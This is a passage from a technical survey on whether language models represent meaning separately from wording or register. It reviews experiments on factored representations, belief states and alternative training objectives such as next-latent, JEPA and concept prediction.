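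After 30 passes through the data, the similarities followed shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. Red circles resembled red squares and blue circles more than they resembled blue squares, although nothing in the answers indicated that "red circle" and "red square" had anything in common. Separate, perpendicular vectors for colour and shape would produce this pattern. By 10,000 passes, the similarities had moved a long way toward a pattern based on the answers alone. The largest models showed both phases most strongly, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the early structure.

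A language with subjects, verbs and objects gave a similar result, but some structure remained at the end when word frequencies were unequal. In a language with nested phrases, the narrowest models, with 8 or 16 dimensions, kept more of this structure than wider ones. Grouping by answer was generally strongest near the output, while similarities based on shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers. This fits the finding that language models share content across languages mainly in their middle layers.

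The researchers also reproduced the two phases in a model that only adds up word vectors, so the phases require neither attention nor depth. That model collapsed when it scaled each sum to a length of one, but without the scaling it ended with the arrangement based on shared attributes. A single detail of the architecture can therefore determine whether the early structure fades.

### The same image from a disordered network

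Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good predictions imply well-organised representations. They hypothesise that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce representations that are fractured, with one idea in several disconnected copies, and entangled, so that changing one thing disturbs another. They contrast this with a unified factored representation. In a fractured model, one mechanism might distinguish "child" from "kid" and an unrelated one might distinguish "father" from "dad".

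Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the image. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed goal. They gave the second an equivalent architecture and trained it from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

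The images look identical, but the networks differ inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons respond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. The trained network has no comparable symmetry in any of its 12 hidden layers, and changing its weights only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues also looked for less visible order by examining combinations of neurons and changing weights in random directions, but found none.

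This disproves any general claim that a low loss guarantees separation. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the network was trained on a single image of a skull. There were no examples in which the mouth changed and the eyes stayed the same, so nothing in the data distinguished them as separate factors. The Picbreeder network descended from a long series of other images, including symmetrical shapes and simple faces, and so had a history of variation that the trained network lacked. Missing variation does not explain the failure on symmetry, which was present in the image but which training still did not use.

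Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more varied examples might unify a network's representations, and that modern architectures may already help. They tested language models only by their answers. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but got the total of chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but failed at the same task with words. When it changed "I" to "you", it also changed "am" to "are" or "were", although the instructions said to leave that word alone.

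Such failures suggest that a skill depends on the objects it is applied to, but they could have other causes, such as a strong habit of writing grammatical sentences. The skulls show that a network's output reveals little about its internal organisation. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internals, which found that a network trained on Othello moves tracked the board with many narrow rules, and that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. These findings concern rules and arithmetic rather than meaning and wording. The swaps of "France" for "China" in Claude gave mixed evidence on whether a model reuses one representation for several facts.

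### Does the organisation matter, and can training improve it?

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the way a network organises its knowledge affects what it forgets during further training. One of their examples is the function y = |x|. A network built by hand can compute it as

y = k · (max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0)),

where one weight k sets the slope on both sides. They trained networks on positive values of x only, first toward a different slope and then back to the original, and repeated this many times. In the ideal case the negative side changes and recovers together with the positive side, because both depend on k. In a network that learned the function from scratch, weights that fit the positive side may have unrelated effects on the negative side, and the damage accumulates.

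Hand-built networks forgot much less than conventionally trained ones, as did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images. But a jump to a very different slope could break even the hand-built network's organisation. A comparable test for register would be to fine-tune a language model on formal sentences about children and check whether its sentences about parents become more formal too. If they did, the model would probably be using one mechanism for both.

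A different approach adds a term to the loss. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the main network's hidden activity, then train the main network both to do its task and to make its activity easy for the autoencoder to compress. With this term, networks that drew a butterfly developed more regular internal patterns.

They also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, one ordinary transformer fitted the training problems within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve nearly all the others. The extra term reduced the median number of steps by a factor of about 12. The comparison counts only the main network's steps, not the work of training the autoencoder.

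Sheppard and colleagues show that the ordinary transformer also developed regular patterns eventually, so the new term mainly sped up something that training with weight decay could do by itself. Longer training helped in this task, whereas in the colour and shape language it gradually removed the structure.

### Why the experiments disagree

The most important difference may be how uncertain the next token is. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, several tokens are possible at each step, and their probabilities reflect all five processes, so a network has to track each process to get those probabilities right. In the colour and shape language, the context always determines the answer, so a network can keep lowering its loss by pushing the eight answers apart, whatever they have in common.

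The next token in ordinary text is usually uncertain. Where tokens carry several bits of entropy on average, a model can bring its loss near zero only by memorising the text. Developers usually train on most text only once or a few times, which makes complete memorisation unlikely. Full collapse therefore seems improbable in a large language model, though it could occur locally in passages that appear many times. *Structure Before Collapse* leaves open what happens when a model sees each example once. It also notes that short contexts do repeat with different continuations, and that these might help establish the early structure.

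Variation in the data also matters. The five processes occur in all combinations, but the skull occurs in only one version. This could explain why the skull network failed to separate the mouth from the eyes, but it cannot explain the collapse in the colour and shape language, which included every combination. Spare capacity alone does not explain the disagreement either. Wider networks collapsed further when each context had one answer, while Shai and colleagues' networks still used few dimensions when they had room for many more.

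The studies also measure different things. Shai and colleagues examined where a network stores its belief states, whereas Kumar and colleagues examined how its weights compute an output. A language model could have a factored representation of register, stored along one direction in its middle layers, and still compute register in a fractured way, using unrelated mechanisms for emails and novels.

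None of the artificial tasks closely resembles writing. Real texts have no fixed list of contents, and their registers are not processes that run independently in the background. An intermediate experiment could use artificial text in which content and register vary freely, while controlling the share of words like "sick" and the number of passes through the data. If the theory of predictive vectors applies to language, the number of dimensions should grow with the share of such words. If repetition causes collapse, the shift from "child" to "kid" should become less parallel to the shift from "father" to "dad" with more passes, beginning in the last layer.

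## Training targets other than the exact next token

Most of the experiments on artificial data varied the data, the network or the length of training, but other researchers have changed the training target. If separating content from form does not help a model predict exact tokens, a model trained to predict something else should represent content and form differently.

### How far next-token training already reaches

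Because later positions attend to the hidden state at position t, next-token training rewards a model for storing more there than the next token requires. Let h be the state at position t after some layer, and let L_u be the loss on the prediction made at position u. Training then changes h according to

∂L_t/∂h + Σ ∂L_u/∂h, summed over later positions u.

After the last attention layer the sum is zero, but in the middle layers of a long text it can have hundreds of terms.

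Suppose a text begins "My kid starts school on Monday". The word after "kid" would probably be the same if the writer had used "child". Fifty words later, the content of "kid" helps to predict "teacher", and its register helps to predict "dad" rather than "father", so training on later words favors keeping both. In the earlier four-word example, ignoring a factor that was 80 percent certain added 0.278 bits of loss per word. If register affects ten later words and the person's identity affects four, remembering register reduces the total loss by 2.8 bits and remembering the person reduces it by 1.1. The benefit of storing register at any one position is probably smaller than 2.8 bits, because register is evident in most sentences, while a writer may state a fact only once.

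*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes precisely what an ideal predictor has to keep. The paper calls this a belief state, which is another name for the predictive vector in the experiment with five hidden processes. One of its examples is a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. After "01", the random bit must come next. After "10", the next token could be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token has a 50 percent chance of being 0 in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25 percent chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that doesn't distinguish these cases can predict the next token equally well, but may predict the one after it less well.

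They trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to look for belief states in the residual stream. For a process with three states, they found the predicted arrangement of beliefs, a fractal, in a two-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional final hidden state. Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. Here many distinct belief states give the same next-token probabilities, and no single layer, including the final one, represented them well, but the layers taken together did. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the true distances (R² of 0.95) and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31).

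The regression is a probe, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the networks use these beliefs to make updates. Their processes also had only three to five states and two or three tokens. Still, the result supports the idea that next-token training makes a network retain information that matters only later.

In language, the belief-state argument applies to register as well as content. Shai and colleagues suggest that a model has to identify from context which user's text it is reading, and the same reasoning applies to a writer's style. An ideal predictor can treat two paraphrases as the same only if the difference between them no longer changes what it expects, as when "kid" replaces "child" once, deep in a long legal document. The argument therefore explains why models store much more content than they need to predict the next token, but not why they would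 store it separately from form.

### A belief state at the output

In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) define a belief state as a vector from which one can sample the whole rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. They prove that a model can predict the next token perfectly even if the input to its output head is not a belief state. For example, in the sequence of 0, 1 and a random bit, the contexts "01" and "10" could share a last hidden state because they need the same next-token probabilities, but no single vector could give the right continuations for both. The theorem does not show how often this happens in trained models.

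Training a model to predict several future tokens from the same vector does not guarantee a belief state either. Suppose each of the next two words is equally likely to be formal or casual. In one text the two words always match, and in another they are independent. A model that predicts each word separately gives the same probabilities in both cases, so its vector does not have to distinguish the two texts.

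Hu and colleagues' model has one network that reads the beginning of a text and another that reads an ending. The model predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. If it predicts both perfectly, the vector for the beginning must be a belief state, because the model can generate the rest of the text from it in reverse, starting with the last token. They tested the model on finding a path through a graph with several arms. Standard next-token models did no better than choosing an arm at random, while the new model solved all three versions of the task.

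A belief state of this kind has to encode register, because sampling the rest of a text means sampling its exact words. The new objective puts more information into one vector but does not reward any particular arrangement of that information.

### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, describe a cheaper way to obtain belief states. They add a small network that takes the last hidden state h_t and the next token and predicts the next hidden state, h_(t+1). The training loss is

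next-token loss + λ₁ · state error + λ₂ · prediction error,

where the state error compares the predicted hidden state with the actual one, and the prediction error compares the token probabilities that the two states produce. If the model meets both the next-token and the next-state objective perfectly, h_t must be a belief state. It gives the probabilities of the next token, the small network turns h_t and that token into h_(t+1), and the process can repeat to the end of the text.

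One of their tests resembles a test of paraphrase. They trained models on random taxi routes through Manhattan and looked at pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. An ideal model should continue both routes identically, since only their histories differ. The standard model did so in 65 percent of cases and the next-latent model in 71 percent. The effective number of dimensions in the hidden states was 160.1 for the standard model and 52.7 for the next-latent model. A model that predicted several future tokens separately had 57.7 but continued the two routes identically in only 64 percent of cases, so using fewer dimensions is poor evidence that a model treats equivalent histories alike.

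Next-latent prediction encourages a model to drop history that makes no difference later. A taxi's route to an intersection doesn't affect which turns are legal from there, so an ideal model can forget it. The comparison with paraphrase has an important limit, because the register of a text usually does affect what comes later.

Teoh and colleagues also trained models on short stories and used linear probes to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead. The next-latent models' hidden states gave the best long-range predictions. Here too, information about either content or register can improve the predictions.

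### Why predicting an average can discard content

Other systems are trained to predict vectors instead of exact words. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network predicts the vector for a missing part of its input instead of the part itself. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of the possible target vectors, weighted by their probabilities. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* argues that this suits images better than text, because nearby parts of an image leave little doubt about a missing patch, while a gap in a sentence may have several quite different completions.

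Such a loss can favour representing register less strongly, as the toy vectors for "child" (a + b) and "kid" (a − b) show. If the context makes clear that the word refers to a young person but not which register it has, the average of the two vectors is a. Predicting a leaves an error of 1, the squared length of b, which encodes register. The network that produces the target vectors can reduce this error by shrinking b. This looks like the pressure, missing from next-token training, to represent only content.

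But suppose the register is clearly formal and the word could be "child" or "father", with vectors a + b and −a + b. The average is b, and the network can reduce its error by shrinking a, the content. A squared-error target thus tends to preserve whatever the context makes predictable. In ordinary text that is often the register, while much of the content is new, so this kind of loss, used alone, could discard the content and keep the register.

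The paper describes a text model the size of BERT-Large, trained on 100,000 sentences to predict the vectors of missing spans. During training, the vectors for different inputs grew more alike, and they were of little use for other tasks. An image model trained with a matched procedure did not collapse in this way. Repeating the text experiment with five different samples of sentences gave the same pattern. The paper concludes that a vector target for language has to preserve several plausible completions.

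### Predicting sentences and groups of tokens

The model in *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) predicts the SONAR embedding of the next sentence instead of the next token, and SONAR's decoder turns that embedding into words. One version uses diffusion, which generates a vector from random noise, so it can produce the embedding of one plausible sentence instead of an average of several. The paper describes a concept as independent of language and medium, and reports better results in many languages than existing language models of the same size. Qiu and colleagues, in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, extended the approach to images and video, and their model outperformed other vision-language models in 61 of 62 languages.

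These multilingual results may be largely due to SONAR, which represents many languages in one space before the model makes any prediction. But SONAR vectors evidently still contain register, because the decoded comments became more formal when Wibisono and Wang moved the vectors along one direction. A model that predicts these vectors therefore has to predict register too. It can leave the choice of exact tokens to the decoder, which recombines content and form.

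*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller units. Its model, ConceptLM, averages the hidden states of every four tokens into a "concept". It predicts the next concept as a mixture of learned vectors, then adds this prediction to the hidden states of the individual tokens. A decoder uses the sums to predict the exact next token. Training combines the usual next-token loss with the squared error of the predicted concept and a loss that fits the learned vectors to the data.

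The term "concept" overstates how abstract this average is. If every word were one token, "Entry is free for every kid under twelve" would give one concept for "Entry is free for" and another for "every kid under twelve". In the versions based on GPT-2, the model takes the average before the first layer. Replacing "kid" with "child" therefore changes the concept by a quarter of the difference between their two embeddings, so the target still contains information about the wording, although averaging blurs it. In the versions based on Pythia and Llama, the model takes the average after the first layer, where hidden states probably still identify individual words.

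The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model of this kind, with 8.9 billion parameters. The model averages groups of four hidden states after 16 layers, uses eight more layers to predict the next concept, and produces tokens with a 16-layer decoder. At that depth the averages may well represent shared content, given what other researchers have found in middle layers. However, the report evaluates the model by its loss and task scores, which do not measure how much wording the averages retain.

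### Matching two versions of the same content

None of these objectives tells a model that "child" and "kid" mean the same thing. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, supply that information with pairs of texts that express the same content, such as a description in English and the corresponding code. Their loss is

next-token loss + λ · d( Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code) ).

Here Enc is the last layer's hidden state at the final token, and d measures the difference between two vectors using cosine similarity. The same language model is the predictor, Pred, with up to four special tokens added to the end of the text. An attention mask stops tokens in either version from attending to the other. The extra term rewards the model for ignoring whatever the two versions do not share, while the next-token loss still trains it to predict the exact text.

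The main comparison used a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the distance between the vectors for a description and its expression, while adding the extra term greatly reduced it. The two models had almost identical next-token losses, but the share of correct expressions was about 19 percentage points higher for the model trained with the extra term.

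Huang and colleagues conclude that next-token training does not implicitly bring the representations of the two versions closer together. Their measurement supports this for the last layer, where a model has to prepare an exact token. Wu and colleagues found that English and code shared representations mainly in earlier layers, so the distance at the last layer is a poor test of whether a model separates content from format in earlier ones.

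Huang and colleagues also subtracted the vector for each expression from the vector for its description, and measured how much the differences varied in each direction. They varied orders of magnitude less after training with the extra term than after ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues infer that the difference between the two formats lies in a narrow subspace. This comes closer to measuring separation than a task score does. But the variation would also fall if all the vectors moved closer together, including those for different contents, and these values alone cannot rule that out.

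The extra term also helped when they trained the model from random weights. Accuracy on the regular expressions rose from 54.38 to 60.59 percent, counting an answer as correct if it began with the right expression. In another experiment, they trained the model on groups of five paraphrases to predict each paraphrase's vector from the previous one's. After ordinary fine-tuning, this model did better at judging the sentiment of film and business reviews. Training on paraphrases is a more direct way to teach a model to ignore register, but the sentiment scores do not show whether it learned to.

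Balestriero and LeCun's experiment with photograph captions did measure the representation, but it also relied on pairs, which identify the differences a model should ignore. Ordinary text rarely comes with such pairs, and the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) calls this the main limitation of LLM-JEPA. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, argue that closely aligning the vectors of paired versions does not necessarily make predictions accurate or stable. They added a memory of earlier training pairs and report better results than LLM-JEPA on four datasets.

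### Better scores and separation

The table compares four of these systems with next-token training. All scores are percentages.

| System | Size and training | Measure | Next-token training | With the added target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-latent prediction | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Average over 8 tasks | 58.82 | 59.21 |
| ConceptLM | 774 million parameters in the base model, 8 billion tokens | Average over 9 tasks | 42.8 | 44.0 |
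| NCP-ArchPreview | 8.9 billion parameters, 5.73 trillion tokens | Average over all tasks | 46.59 | 49.04 |
| LLM-JEPA | 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Correct regular expressions | 51.95 | 71.10 |

A higher score could come from better use of content or register, or from more capacity. The next-latent model gained 0.39 points on the tasks, although its next-token loss was about 0.05 bits per token worse. Liu and colleagues gave the standard model two extra layers so that it had as many parameters as ConceptLM. They also compared ConceptLM with ContextLM, a similar model that has no explicit loss for predicting concepts and scored 43.9. At this size, the explicit concept target accounts for almost none of the improvement in task scores, although it did lower the loss slightly.

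NCP-ArchPreview reached the final loss of OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data, after 51.3 percent of the tokens, though NCP-ArchPreview is the larger model. It came close to the loss of a standard model of its own size with 85 percent of the computation, in a comparison over the first 200 billion tokens. In the same experiment, adding the concept loss to the new architecture lowered the next-token loss further, so the target itself seems to help. After a second stage of training, NCP-ArchPreview's lead over OLMo-3-7B on downstream tasks shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59.

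These results measure efficiency and skill, and a model could achieve them with content and form thoroughly entangled. Whether the two are separated would be fairly easy to test directly in NCP-ArchPreview, because the predicted concept is a separate vector that the decoder uses. An experimenter could take a casual text that is about to mention a child and replace its predicted concept with one from a formal text about a father. The swap would also have to cover the other connections from the concept layers to the decoder. The decoder should then write "dad" if the concept contains only content, or "father" if it also contains register. If the decoder still writes "kid", it is getting both content and register from the token states that bypass the concept.
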